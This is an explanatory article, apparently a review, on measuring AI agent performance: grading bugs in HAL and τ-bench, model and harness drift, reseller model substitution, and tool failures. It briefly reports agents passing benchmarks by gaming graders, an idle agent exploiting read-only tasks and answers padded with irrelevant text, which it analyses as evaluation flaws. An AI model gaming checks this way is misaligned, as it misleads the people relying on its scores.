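Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions and applied τ-bench's own grading rule to the episodes it had missed. Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, and the overall gap closed. Generalist still trailed for seven of the nine models, mostly by a few points.

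Most of the gain came from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. Any agent that leaves the database unchanged can pass these tasks, a weakness that Zhu, Jin and colleagues had exploited with their idle agent. Tool-Calling was already getting credit this way, so the comparison is now fairer, but both scores may still be too high. On tasks that require a change to the database, Generalist improved only from 28% to 33%. Those extra passes are more convincing because the agent had made the required change in each of the 23 episodes.

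Liu found two other errors in HAL's published data. HAL's logs often recorded one model call twice, once for the outer software layer and once for the inner one, and the cost calculation counted both. This doubled the reported cost in 70 of 134 runs, including one listed at $149.98 that had cost $74.99.

τ-bench's records of agents' actions also included actions by the grader. To work out the correct final database, the grader replays the reference solution in the environment the agent used, which adds those steps to the same list of actions. The grader's actions appeared in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, yet the complete reference solution was listed. Anyone who used these records to study agents' behavior would attribute some of the grader's actions to the agents.

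HAL's maintainers reproduced all three errors and posted warnings within about five weeks of Liu's report. As of early November 2026, they had not changed the published numbers.

### Errors that change rankings

Some grading errors move every agent's score in the same direction and leave the order alone. Let $\theta_i$ be agent $i$'s true success rate, $f_i$ the share of its successes that the grader fails, and $g_i$ the share of its failures that the grader passes. Its recorded score is then, on average,

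$$s_i = (1-f_i)\,\theta_i + g_i\,(1-\theta_i)$$

If $f$ and $g$ are the same for two agents, the recorded difference is

$$s_1 - s_2 = (1-f-g)(\theta_1-\theta_2)$$

The better agent stays ahead as long as the two grading error rates, $f$ and $g$, add up to less than 1, but the gap shrinks, so a test needs more tasks to detect it. If 20% of true successes are graded as failures and 10% of true failures are graded as successes, a true lead of 10 points appears as 7.

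Scoring errors can change the ranking of agents when the error rates differ between them. Generalist's recorded success rate was 30% and its corrected rate was 43%, so about 30% of its successes had been counted as failures, compared with almost none of Tool-Calling's. Two harnesses with equal true success rates therefore appeared 13 points apart. HAL also doubled costs unevenly across agents, which distorted comparisons that would have held if it had doubled every cost.

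A faulty answer key looks like an error that all agents share, but it can affect them differently. Cuadron and colleagues tested three models on the original airline tasks and on their corrected version, averaging three runs each:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 went from last on the original tasks to first on the corrected ones. With only 50 tasks, the 6-point spread in the original scores could easily be chance, but GPT-5's 20-point lead over Qwen3-Thinking on the corrected tasks probably isn't. GPT-5 may follow the policy more closely than the other models, and so have lost more points where the original answer key violated it. The corrected version also has clearer instructions, which may have helped some models more than others.

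When websites break, the agent that ran first can have an advantage, as with the order-lookup outage in the refund example. OSWorld's Chrome section had 13 more working tasks before the websites changed.

Correctly fixing a benchmark's grader can still change the order of its leaderboard. The maintainers of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, fixed the grader for its banking tasks and warned that scores from before and after the fix were not comparable. When Liu re-graded saved episodes with the new version, no pass became a fail. But the fix reversed the order of four pairs on the official leaderboard of 17 entries, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

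Another update introduced new criteria for 14 airline tasks, which changed 77 of 800 saved episodes from pass to fail or from fail to pass. In a further update, the re-grading program rebuilt the environment for four files of telecom episodes without the customer's tools. Their scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the program still printed them as normal results. Liu notes that none of these errors changes which generation of models is stronger, so the leaderboards remain usable as rough guides, but they are less reliable for choosing between two harnesses or two models of similar ability.

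### What the papers disclose

Liu could trace these errors because HAL and τ²-bench publish their records. Readers of a benchmark paper usually have less information. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. The scores came from different harnesses, and after an afternoon of reading, the two researchers still weren't sure which to cite.

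They then scored twelve benchmark papers on how fully each described the benchmark version, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the causes of failure. Each item was scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The eight agent papers averaged 0.38, and the four papers on older benchmarks without tools averaged 0.66. AgentBench scored highest among the agent papers, at 0.70, while SWE-bench and GAIA, a test of general assistants, each scored 0.20.

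None of the eight agent papers reported the tokens, time or money used to run the models. None fully specified its environment image, the packaged copy of the software in which the agent works. Some identified an image by its tag, but the image's owner can later move that tag to a different image. A digest, which is computed from the image's contents, would identify the exact image.

The averages are rough because one auditor scored everything in a single pass. The scoring of cost also looks inconsistent. MBPP, one of the older benchmarks, got full marks for reporting the computation used in training, but SWE-bench reported it too and got zero. Without cost, the averages would be 0.47 and 0.71, so most of the gap would remain. A low score means that an outsider would struggle to repeat the experiment or explain a different result, not that the experiment was bad.

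### Bugs and open-ended tasks

Many of the largest errors are ordinary bugs. Programmers can make the grader run after every episode, count each model call once, keep test files out of the agent's reach and remove test tasks from a prompt. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has adopted many task corrections from outside audits, including work by Amazon and Anthropic. Tasks on live websites need repeated repair because the sites keep changing.

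Liu expects more bugs like the ungraded episodes, because each new harness can end a conversation in its own way and many graders run only after a particular ending. The inference is reasonable, but Liu examined only two leaderboards, so nobody knows how common such bugs are.

Other faults arise because an agent that can act freely can reach a goal in many ways, and the grader must recognise all of them. In one τ-bench task, the answer key accepted a flight booking with no checked bags but rejected an equally valid one with three free bags. Cuadron and colleagues fixed this by listing both outcomes. Listing every acceptable outcome is feasible for a bag count, but not for a program or a research report.

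A more lenient grader will reject correct work less often, but it may also pass more bad work. WebArena's grader already made both kinds of error. Dong and colleagues found that it had rejected correct answers, and Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that its text matching let agents pass with irrelevant material in their answers.

In some cases even experts don't agree on what a correct result would be. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) corrects a benchmark in which agents prepare data tables. It fixes many grading errors in code, such as a script that treated "true" and 1 as different answers. But for 30 columns of the answer key, experts trying to establish the right interpretation agreed with one another only 57.8% of the time on average. The corrected version leaves out those columns, 1.2% of the total, because there was no reliable answer for them.

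## What happens when the model or its harness changes?

Even with a sound answer key and a working grader, a score describes only the agent that took the test, and both its model and its harness can change afterwards. Suppose the shop tests its refund agent in January and then lets it handle real returns. By June, customers could be dealing with a different agent for any of four reasons:

| Change | In the refund example | Does pinning the model prevent it? |
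|---|---|---|
| Announced upgrade | The shop moves to the provider's newer model | Yes, until the provider retires the old one |
| Unannounced change behind the same name | The provider changes the model or how it runs it | Only partly |
| New provider for the "same" model | The shop switches to a cheaper reseller | No |
| Harness change | An update gives the model new instructions or settings | No, the shop has to pin the harness as well |

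Pinning a model means calling one identified release, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, instead of a general name that the provider redirects to newer models over time. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, read the documentation and contracts of six model providers and found that pinning guarantees less than it seems to. Anthropic made the firmest promise that a pinned model would stay the same, but that promise did not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, and that this can change the same model's output. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. The shop could avoid all of this by downloading an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are available to anyone, and running it on its own computers.

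### Announced upgrades

In the best-known early study of model drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. When asked whether a number was prime, GPT-4 was right 84.0% of the time in March and 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but GPT-4's average answer fell from 638 characters in March to 4 in June, just enough for a yes or no. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as submitted and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%.

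Part of the drop in the code score came from formatting. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the June version added non-code text that stopped its answers from running. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes the software engineer Simon Willison making a similar point about Markdown backticks, which mark text as code. With the extra text removed, the June version passed about 70% of the problems, compared with about 50% for the March version.

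The result on prime numbers also depends on the choice of questions. The study's first version used only primes. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June one almost always "composite", so the two were about equally bad. In Chen and colleagues' later version, with 500 primes and 500 composites, the March model still scored 33 points higher. The results probably differ because Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites, many of which are even or end in 5.

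Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that GPT-4's behavior had changed but that nothing in the study showed a loss of capability. This is a fair reading of the code result, but software written to accept bare code can still break when the model adds backticks. The test compared two snapshots that OpenAI offered separately, so it is better evidence of what an upgrade can do than of silent drift, though it is sometimes cited as evidence of the latter. For example, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) say in *Test Before You Deploy* that the fall from 52% to 10% happened without any version change.

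With agents, the effect of a model upgrade also depends on the harness. In *AgentSPEX*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran three harnesses, including their own of the same name, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with Claude Opus 4.5 and then with its successor, Opus 4.6.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | AgentSPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 75.6% | 71.2% | 77.0% |
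| Change in points | −1.2 | −6.8 | −0.2 |

The newer model did not improve any of the three scores. The unpaired standard error of each change is about 2.7 points, so the drops for mini-SWE-agent and AgentSPEX could easily be due to chance. Live-SWE-agent's drop is about 2.5 standard errors, which would be unusual by chance. A paired analysis would be more precise, but it requires knowing how many tasks changed outcome. If 20% did, the standard error would be about 2.0 points and Live-SWE-agent's drop would be 3.4 standard errors.

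There are still two reasons to be careful with the 6.8-point difference. The 78.0% starting score combines the result in Live-SWE-agent's own paper with a local rerun, so the two scores being compared came from different procedures. Bjarnason and colleagues also found that single runs on these 500 tasks can differ by up to 6 points by chance.

Wang, Huang and colleagues suggest that harnesses are more fragile when their prompts are mixed with program code, and the score of their own harness did change least. But Live-SWE-agent's drop was only 5.6 points larger than mini-SWE-agent's, and the standard error of that difference is about 3.8 points if the four scores are independent. The experiment gives decent evidence that one harness did worse after the upgrade, but only weak evidence that some harnesses handle upgrades better than others.

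### Unannounced changes behind the same name

Some silent changes are faults. Chishti and colleagues describe how, in August 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure misrouted up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and corrupted some of its output, even though customers were still calling the same model through the same API.

In other cases the cause is unknown. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart. In the second test, the mix of harmful and helpful behavior in its long conversations had flipped. OpenAI could point that name to updated versions of the model, so a redirect may explain the change.

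Providers are less likely to redirect a model name that includes a date. Facchini had gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 read a start-up's pitch and a profile of its founder, then decide how much to invest. The profiles differed only in the founder's name, gender and university. The model made 5,400 decisions on 14 September 2025 and another 5,400 exactly a year later, with byte-identical prompts. It gave more money to founders from elite universities both times, but their advantage fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. Five weeks after the second test, the advantage was 0.38, so ordinary variation between runs seems too small to explain the change.

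The statistical evidence for a change is mixed. Nine effects tested together, including those of gender and origin, differed between the two years (p = 0.005), but no single effect differed under the stricter of Facchini's two analyses, which accounts for the small number of founder names. The software didn't record which model had answered in 2025, so even if the change is real, the outputs can't show whether OpenAI ran the same model differently or replaced it.

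The most dramatic reported change involves the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which Liu Zewen (2026) used as a judge in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*. A DeepSeek model answered questions using various prompting strategies, GPT-4o chose the better of two answers, and the agent gave more weight to strategies that won. Liu Zewen measured how much practice on one type of task changed the agent's final weights on another. In May 2026, the effect was large in all eight runs, averaging 1.18 on a scale where anything above 0.5 counts as strong. In June, it was exactly zero in all eight.

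Liu Zewen calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation, but nobody observed one. Both sets of runs accessed GPT-4o through a third-party proxy. On 27 June, the same snapshot again showed a strong effect (0.99) when accessed through a different service. If OpenAI had permanently changed the snapshot, that test should also have shown zero effect.

The proxy may have switched to another model in June, or the judge's replies may not have reached the code that updates the weights. Weights that never changed would produce the exact zero seen in every run. Liu Zewen excluded another GPT-4o result, also all zeros, as a data artifact. The DeepSeek model ran under an undated name, so it could have changed as well. This is a single case with an inferred cause, and it can't show how often dated snapshots change.

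### The same model from a different provider

Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models. To save money, a provider may quantize a model, which means storing its parameters at lower precision. It may also add a watermark to the text or get a setting wrong. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for such differences. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the provider's API and from a trusted reference copy, and computes

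$$D = \bar{k}_{RR} + \bar{k}_{AA} - 2\,\bar{k}_{RA}$$

Here $k$ is the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or piece of a word). The three terms average $k$ over pairs of reference answers, pairs of API answers, and mixed pairs with one of each. If both sets come from the same distribution, mixed pairs match at about as many positions on average as the other pairs, so $D$ is close to zero. To see how large $D$ gets by chance, the auditor computes it many times for two sets of reference answers.

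In simulations with about 10 answers per prompt, the test detected a typical distortion 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each. They found that 11 of 31 endpoints differed from the weights Meta had released, whereas a test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag only one or two if all 31 served those weights. Some of the 11 differed more from the released weights than an entirely different model would have.

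A flagged endpoint may still be running the right weights. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of five models fixed and added a system prompt, a standing instruction that a provider can insert without the customer seeing it. Gao and colleagues' test flagged the model in 10 of 15 cases. For three of the five models, a system prompt containing only a single space was enough to trigger the flag.

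AgentProv compares models by the tools they choose instead of the text they write. In each of 20 situations, it gives a model 50 attempts to choose among several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar services. It distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and flagged only one of the 15 cases with an added system prompt. Of nine real endpoints, it flagged two, while the text-based test flagged eight. Only the providers know what those endpoints were running, so these results don't show which test was right.

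Which test is better depends on what the auditor wants to know. Wang, Zhao and colleagues want to identify the weights, so they count it as a false alarm when a test flags a hidden system prompt. But a hidden prompt is a real change for an auditor checking whether an old benchmark score still applies, because the prompt is part of the agent's policy $\pi$. A test that ignores the prompt could miss a reason for the score to change.

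Some resellers also substitute a different model for the one they advertise. Wang, Zhao and colleagues summarise another group's survey of resellers, in which 45.8% of 24 endpoints failed an identity check and at least one sold GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, as GPT-5. A provider could also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests, which is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) scores how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model, allowing for the different configurations that honest providers use. With 200 requests, it detected substitution in 10% of requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and in one such setting it caught none.

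When a provider substitutes another model on a small share of calls, it affects a larger share of agent episodes, because each episode makes many calls. If an episode takes 20 model calls and the provider sends 10% of calls to a cheaper model at random, about 88% of episodes will include at least one call to it. One bad call, such as a refund for the wrong amount, can fail the task.

A reseller can also serve the right model with less reasoning than the customer paid for. To test for this, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, send the same problem twice in random order, once requesting the paid effort level and once requesting a lower one. If the reseller gives both requests the low effort, either answer is equally likely to be better, and the paid level would win seven times in a row only 0.8% of the time. A run of such wins is evidence that the reseller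 is honest. Six of the seven resellers they tested failed on at least one model. Some had lowered the effort, while others had raised it on requests for little or no reasoning, which increases the bill when customers pay by the token.

### Three changes to Claude Code

The maker of a harness can cause the same kind of trouble by accident. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three product changes that affected Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Customers who called the models directly through the API noticed nothing, because the models had not changed.

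| Change | Introduced | Undone | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic made the effort change deliberately. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default. The evaluations detected the loss in this case, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. Most users kept the default even after the company made the setting more visible, and it restored high effort when users complained.

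The second change was meant to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for over an hour, by clearing the model's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, the harness cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it repeat itself and pick odd tools. Because the reasoning was missing, the system also had to reprocess text it would otherwise have stored, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits sooner.

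The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, so a test that starts a new session and runs it without a pause would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to diagnose, one by hiding it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

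The third change came with the release of Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. Anthropic added an instruction to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in the final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

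Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline, and at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. It now plans to have more staff use the public version, run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever the system prompt changes, and release risky changes gradually.

### How many tasks does it take to notice a drop?

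If the 3% drop means 3 percentage points, a typical benchmark would probably have missed it. Suppose a team runs the old and new versions of an agent on the same $n$ tasks. Let $q$ be the share of tasks whose outcome changes in either direction, and $\delta$ the true drop in the success rate. The paired standard error is then about $\sqrt{q/n}$, leaving out a very small term. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the drop must be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

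$$n \approx \frac{2.8^2\, q}{\delta^2}$$

| Tasks that change outcome | To find a 5-point drop | To find a 3-point drop | To find a 2-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 | 870 | 1,960 |
| 20% | 630 | 1,740 | 3,920 |
| 30% | 940 | 2,620 | 5,890 |

If 20% of tasks change outcome, a test on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified has only about a one in three chance of detecting a 3-point drop. The smallest drop it would reliably detect is about 5.6 points, compared with about 18 points for the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. A finding of "no regressions" on tests of these sizes can therefore miss a loss that many users would notice.

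The team needs to know how often outcomes change when the model and harness stay the same. If an agent solves a task 70% of the time, two runs will have different outcomes 42% of the time. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Chen and colleagues found that repeated answers from the same version differed 2.8% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 7.0% for GPT-4. Agents' outcomes are likely to vary more because agents take many steps, but averaging over repeated runs lowers the number of tasks needed to detect a change.

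Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A team that tests every week at the 5% level should expect two or three a year. Zhang, Zhang and Liu avoid this in their effort audits with a method based on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and stakes a fraction $f$ of the current total on each comparison, so a win multiplies the total by $1+f$ and a loss by $1-f$. If wins and losses are equally likely, the total doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check the total after every result and stop at any time. The same method could monitor an agent, with a win for each task that only the old version solves and a loss for each task that only the new one solves.

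An average can also stay the same while the agent gets worse at something important. If a new version fails 10% of tasks that the old one passed, and passes a different 10% that the old one failed, its score doesn't change, but the newly failed tasks might all be refunds. Chishti and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set a separate standard for each type of risk and hold back an update that fails any of them. They tried this with 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models. Login and database code stayed stable from one model to the next, while tasks that required output in a strict format often broke.

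Their trial was small, with three to five runs per prompt, and they chose their thresholds by intuition. One function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. They take this as a hint of a silent change, but ordinary randomness could also explain it. Checking a strict standard takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that an agent gets fewer than 5% of refunds wrong, the shop would need to see it handle 59 test refunds in a row without a mistake.

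### Scores that expire

When the model and harness can change, the success rate is $\theta(\pi_t, P)$, where $\pi_t$ is the agent as it was on date $t$. A benchmark run estimates this rate for one date, so researchers have to ask how long the estimate stays accurate and what should prompt a new test. Facchini calls an audit result "a dated claim about a provider-controlled object".

Evaluation results do not stay valid for any standard length of time. When Facchini repeated the investment test after five weeks, three of five models showed no clear change, but the advantage that Claude Fable 5.1 gave to elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations. Anthropic's instruction to write less lasted four days, so a monthly test could have missed it.

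Facchini argues that audits should follow changes in the model instead of a fixed schedule, and that every response should be labeled with the version that produced it. This would work well for announced upgrades, but a team has to detect silent changes itself. It could run a small check often, such as AgentProv's 1,000 short queries, and repeat the full benchmark when the results differ. The check can't show whether the agent has become better or worse, and it could miss a harness change that matters only late in a long session.

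The old version may also be gone by the time anyone wants to compare it with the new one. Of the four models Facchini tested in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later. OpenAI has since announced that it will shut that model down in January 2027, with three months' notice instead of the six its policy describes. A team can compare a new model with saved results from the old one if the tasks and tools haven't changed. But it can only measure how much the old model's results varied from run to run if it ran the tests more than once while that model was available.

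## What happens when tools are unreliable?

Suppose the shop has pinned its model and harness, and its agent correctly decides to refund $40 for the kettle. The payment system sends the money, but its reply never reaches the harness, which gives the agent a timeout error after 30 seconds. The agent calls the refund tool again. The payment system sends another $40, and this time its reply arrives. The customer has now received $80, even though the agent chose the right tool and arguments both times and nobody was trying to trick it.

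Tools can fail in several ways, and a retry is only sometimes the remedy:

| Fault | What the agent sees | What happened | What a retry does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | The order lookup returns "service unavailable" | Nothing | No harm, and it may work |
| Silent | The lookup returns a normal-looking record, but from before the kettle came back | The tool read an old copy | Nothing, because the agent has no reason to try one |
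| Non-atomic | The refund tool times out | The money went out | Pays the customer twice |

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) calls a tool atomic if its response accurately reflects what the call did to the environment. It lists four ways real tools can fail to be atomic. A call can time out after the tool has acted. An update can take a while to appear, so an immediate check finds the old record. A tool can carry out only part of an action. Another program can change a record after the agent has read it. Non-atomic failures can be visible, as when a refund call times out, or silent, as when a tool reports success after making only half of the changes.

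The lost reply did not affect the refund itself, only what the agent could observe of it. The agent therefore has to estimate

$$b_t(s) = \Pr(s_t = s \mid c_t),$$

the probability that the environment is in state $s$, given everything in the context $c_t$. With trusted tools, a confirmation settles whether the refund went through. After a timeout, both answers remain possible. If 60% of timed-out refunds did go through, retrying pays the customer twice 60% of the time, and stopping leaves her unpaid 40% of the time. Looking for the refund in the ledger is better than either, provided the ledger is up to date.

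Tests of tool use mostly measure whether an agent chooses the right call, but when tools are unreliable, the agent must also infer whether the call worked. Researchers then need to know how much a given mix of faults lowers the agent's success rate. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sets out to measure this loss, $\theta(\pi, P_0) - \theta(\pi, P_h)$, where $\theta$ is the success rate of agent $\pi$, $P_0$ is the environment with working tools, and $P_h$ is the same environment with faults.

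### Which errors do tools return?

In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on nine public benchmarks to base the faults in their study on real ones. They logged 177,700 tool returns, of which 24,510 (13.8%) were errors, and sorted the errors into eight families by wording. An error could match more than one family, so the shares below are shares of all matches.

| Error | Share | Suggested response |
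|---|---|---|
| Server unavailable | 33.6% | Wait and retry, then switch to another server |
| No permission | 17.9% | Get new credentials or ask someone |
| Timeout | 14.7% | Check whether anything changed, then retry |
| Resource not found | 10.5% | Check the identifier or search for the right one |
| Invalid arguments | 10.2% | Correct the call |
| Unspecified failure | 8.3% | Read the error before choosing a response |
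| Too many requests | 4.5% | Wait, or combine several requests into one |
| Connection failure | 0.3% | Retry |

Repeating the same call could help with server errors, timeouts, request limits and connection failures, which make up 53% of the matches. Another 39% involve permissions, missing resources or invalid arguments, where the same call will probably fail again. An agent that retries every failed call would therefore waste many attempts, even if it never made a duplicate payment.

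These errors came from benchmarks, so a deployed system may produce a different mix of errors. The log also doesn't measure how often tools return plausible but wrong data, because Dong, Yang and colleagues collected only recognisable errors.

They then built training environments that replaced each tool return with one of these errors 20% of the time. They drew evenly from the eight families so that the agent would get enough practice with rare ones. The injected faults are therefore realistic in kind but not in frequency. For example, connection failures made up 0.3% of the logged matches but roughly one in eight of the injected faults.

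### Twelve models on ToolBench-X

Tian and colleagues' benchmark, ToolBench-X, has 1,106 tasks and 4,956 tools. The tasks cover everyday subjects such as shopping, budgeting and health, and each has one short correct answer. The tool calls depend on one another in 378 tasks, are independent in 358, and are a mix of the two in 370. A language model wrote the tasks and the tools, then added one of five types of fault to the working tools.

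| Fault type | What goes wrong | Example for the shop | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification drift | The tool no longer matches its documentation | The lookup now expects a differently named field | 42.3% |
| Invocation error | The call loses or changes information on its way to the tool | The order number disappears | 26.0% |
| Execution failure | The tool receives a valid call but times out or crashes | The lookup times out | 32.6% |
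| Output drift | The result is right but has an unexpected form | The price arrives as "40.00 USD" inside another field | 58.1% |
| Cross-source conflict | Several sources are incomplete or disagree | The warehouse and the order database disagree about the kettle | 31.9% |

The scores are averages over the twelve models run on the full test. Every task can still be solved in at least one way, such as by retrying, using another tool or comparing sources. Tian and colleagues checked this by running the intended recovery route automatically, and five reviewers spent 800 hours in total examining the tasks. Without such checks, a low score could be due to faults that made the tasks impossible.

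ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite scored highest, at 51.3%. GPT-5.4 scored 45.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 41.0%, and Kimi-K2.6 came last with 21.2%. Most models did worse on tasks with more tools; Doubao's score, for example, fell from 57.7% with three tools or fewer to 46.2% with five or more.

After an error, the agents next retried the same tool in 44% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, and stopped immediately in fewer than 12%. But models that retried more or made more calls overall were not clearly more accurate. In 48.6% of the failed runs, the agent kept calling tools without recovering. In another 26.7%, it stopped early or returned an invalid answer.

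A score of 51.3% doesn't reveal how many tasks the model would have failed anyway. To measure the loss from faults, Tian and colleagues ran five models on a subset of 200 tasks under four conditions:

| Condition | Score compared with faulty tools and no help |
|---|---|
| Faulty tools, no help | – |
| Ten more rounds after a failed attempt | 3.5 to 11.5 points higher |
| A hint about the fault after a failed attempt | 25.5 to 35.5 points higher |
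| Working tools | Roughly 35 to 50 points higher |

The hints recovered about 60% to 80% of the accuracy lost to faults. Accuracy was 24 to 32 percentage points higher with hints than with only extra rounds. GPT-5.4-Mini, for example, solved 84.0% of the tasks with hints and 52.0% with only extra rounds.

### Is diagnosis the bottleneck?

Tian and colleagues conclude that agents fail mainly because they don't recognise what has gone wrong. Extra rounds give an agent more time but no new information about the fault, while a hint supplies that information. The extra rounds should have helped more if agents knew what was wrong but lacked the time to fix it, and the hints should have helped less if agents couldn't carry out a repair.

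Both groups got a second attempt after failing, so the extra chance to succeed by luck can't account for the 24-point difference. The hints clearly gave the agents something they needed.

The hints may have supplied more than a diagnosis, though, because the benchmark's prompts allow them to specify which fields a tool requires or how to convert a value. A hint such as "the order number went missing, so include it" contains both the diagnosis and the repair. A cleaner test would reveal only the type of fault and leave the agent to work out the response.

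The instructions also allowed an agent at most one retry of a failed tool without a hint. If a lookup needed two retries, an agent that correctly diagnosed a temporary outage would still have had to stop after one. The injected faults followed a fixed schedule, so an agent that started again would probably have run into the same ones. A real outage often ends if the agent waits, which would make extra time more useful than it was here.

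The timing of the hints makes both kinds of help look better than they would be in a shop. The experimenters had the right answers, so they could limit hints to failed attempts. This meant that a misleading hint could never spoil a successful attempt, and the agent didn't have to notice its own failure. In the shop, nobody knows that the kettle record is out of date, so nobody knows to offer a hint.

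The faults are also synthetic. A language model wrote each fault and its hint, and was instructed to make the problem observable and keep the answer reachable. As a result, few of the faults are truly silent. Real faults can be harder to diagnose, and some have no remedy available to the agent.

The experiment is strong evidence that these agents lacked useful information about the faults. It is weaker evidence that they could have fixed the problem after diagnosing it themselves, and the 60% to 80% recovery rate probably won't carry over to real services. Even with hints, the agents did not regain all the lost accuracy.

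### Why did another study find so little damage?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on τ-bench and GAIA. The researchers injected faults into 20% of tool calls and divided each model's accuracy with faults by its accuracy without them, capping the result at 1. Most models scored close to 1, and did so again when the researchers changed the tools' field names and data formats.

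On ToolBench-X, the five models lost at least about 35 points. Accuracy with working tools can't exceed 100%, so they kept at most about 65% of it. The two tests differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Tian and colleagues | Rabanser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of fault | Five types, most of them more than a simple error message | 90% visible errors such as timeouts and request limits |
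| Frequency | A fault in every task | 20% of calls before automatic retries |
| Retries | At most one unguided retry per failed tool | Up to three |
| Changes to the interface | The documentation can be out of date | The agent sees the new field names |
| Tasks | Each task needs all of its tools | Customer service and general research |

The number of faults that reach the agent may matter most. The text of Rabanser and colleagues describes the agent as doing the retrying, but in their pseudocode the code around the tool does it automatically. The three retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so the share of calls that return a fault to the agent is

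$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021,$$

or about 2%. In an episode with ten calls, the agent would see any fault at all only 19% of the time. An agent that failed every time it saw one would still keep 81% of its accuracy. If the experiment ran as the pseudocode describes, a score near 1 is weak evidence that the agent itself can recover.

In the same pseudocode, a call that ends in a fault never reaches the tool, so the agent can always retry safely and the double refund can't happen. Only 5% of the injected faults are incomplete responses, the kind most likely to be mistaken for a normal result.

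Even simple, visible tool errors can hurt an agent's performance when they are frequent. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) had an agent fill gaps in a timetable while randomly rejecting 0%, 10% or 30% of its tool calls. The model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, scored noticeably lower at 10% and lower still at 30%, and scores fell most on tasks with more gaps. It normally took 156 steps per task across the benchmark, so if each step is a tool call, a 10% rejection rate means about 16 rejected calls per task. The benchmark also limits some kinds of query, so the agent may have lost information as well as time when its calls were rejected. The experiment covered only one model and one subject area.

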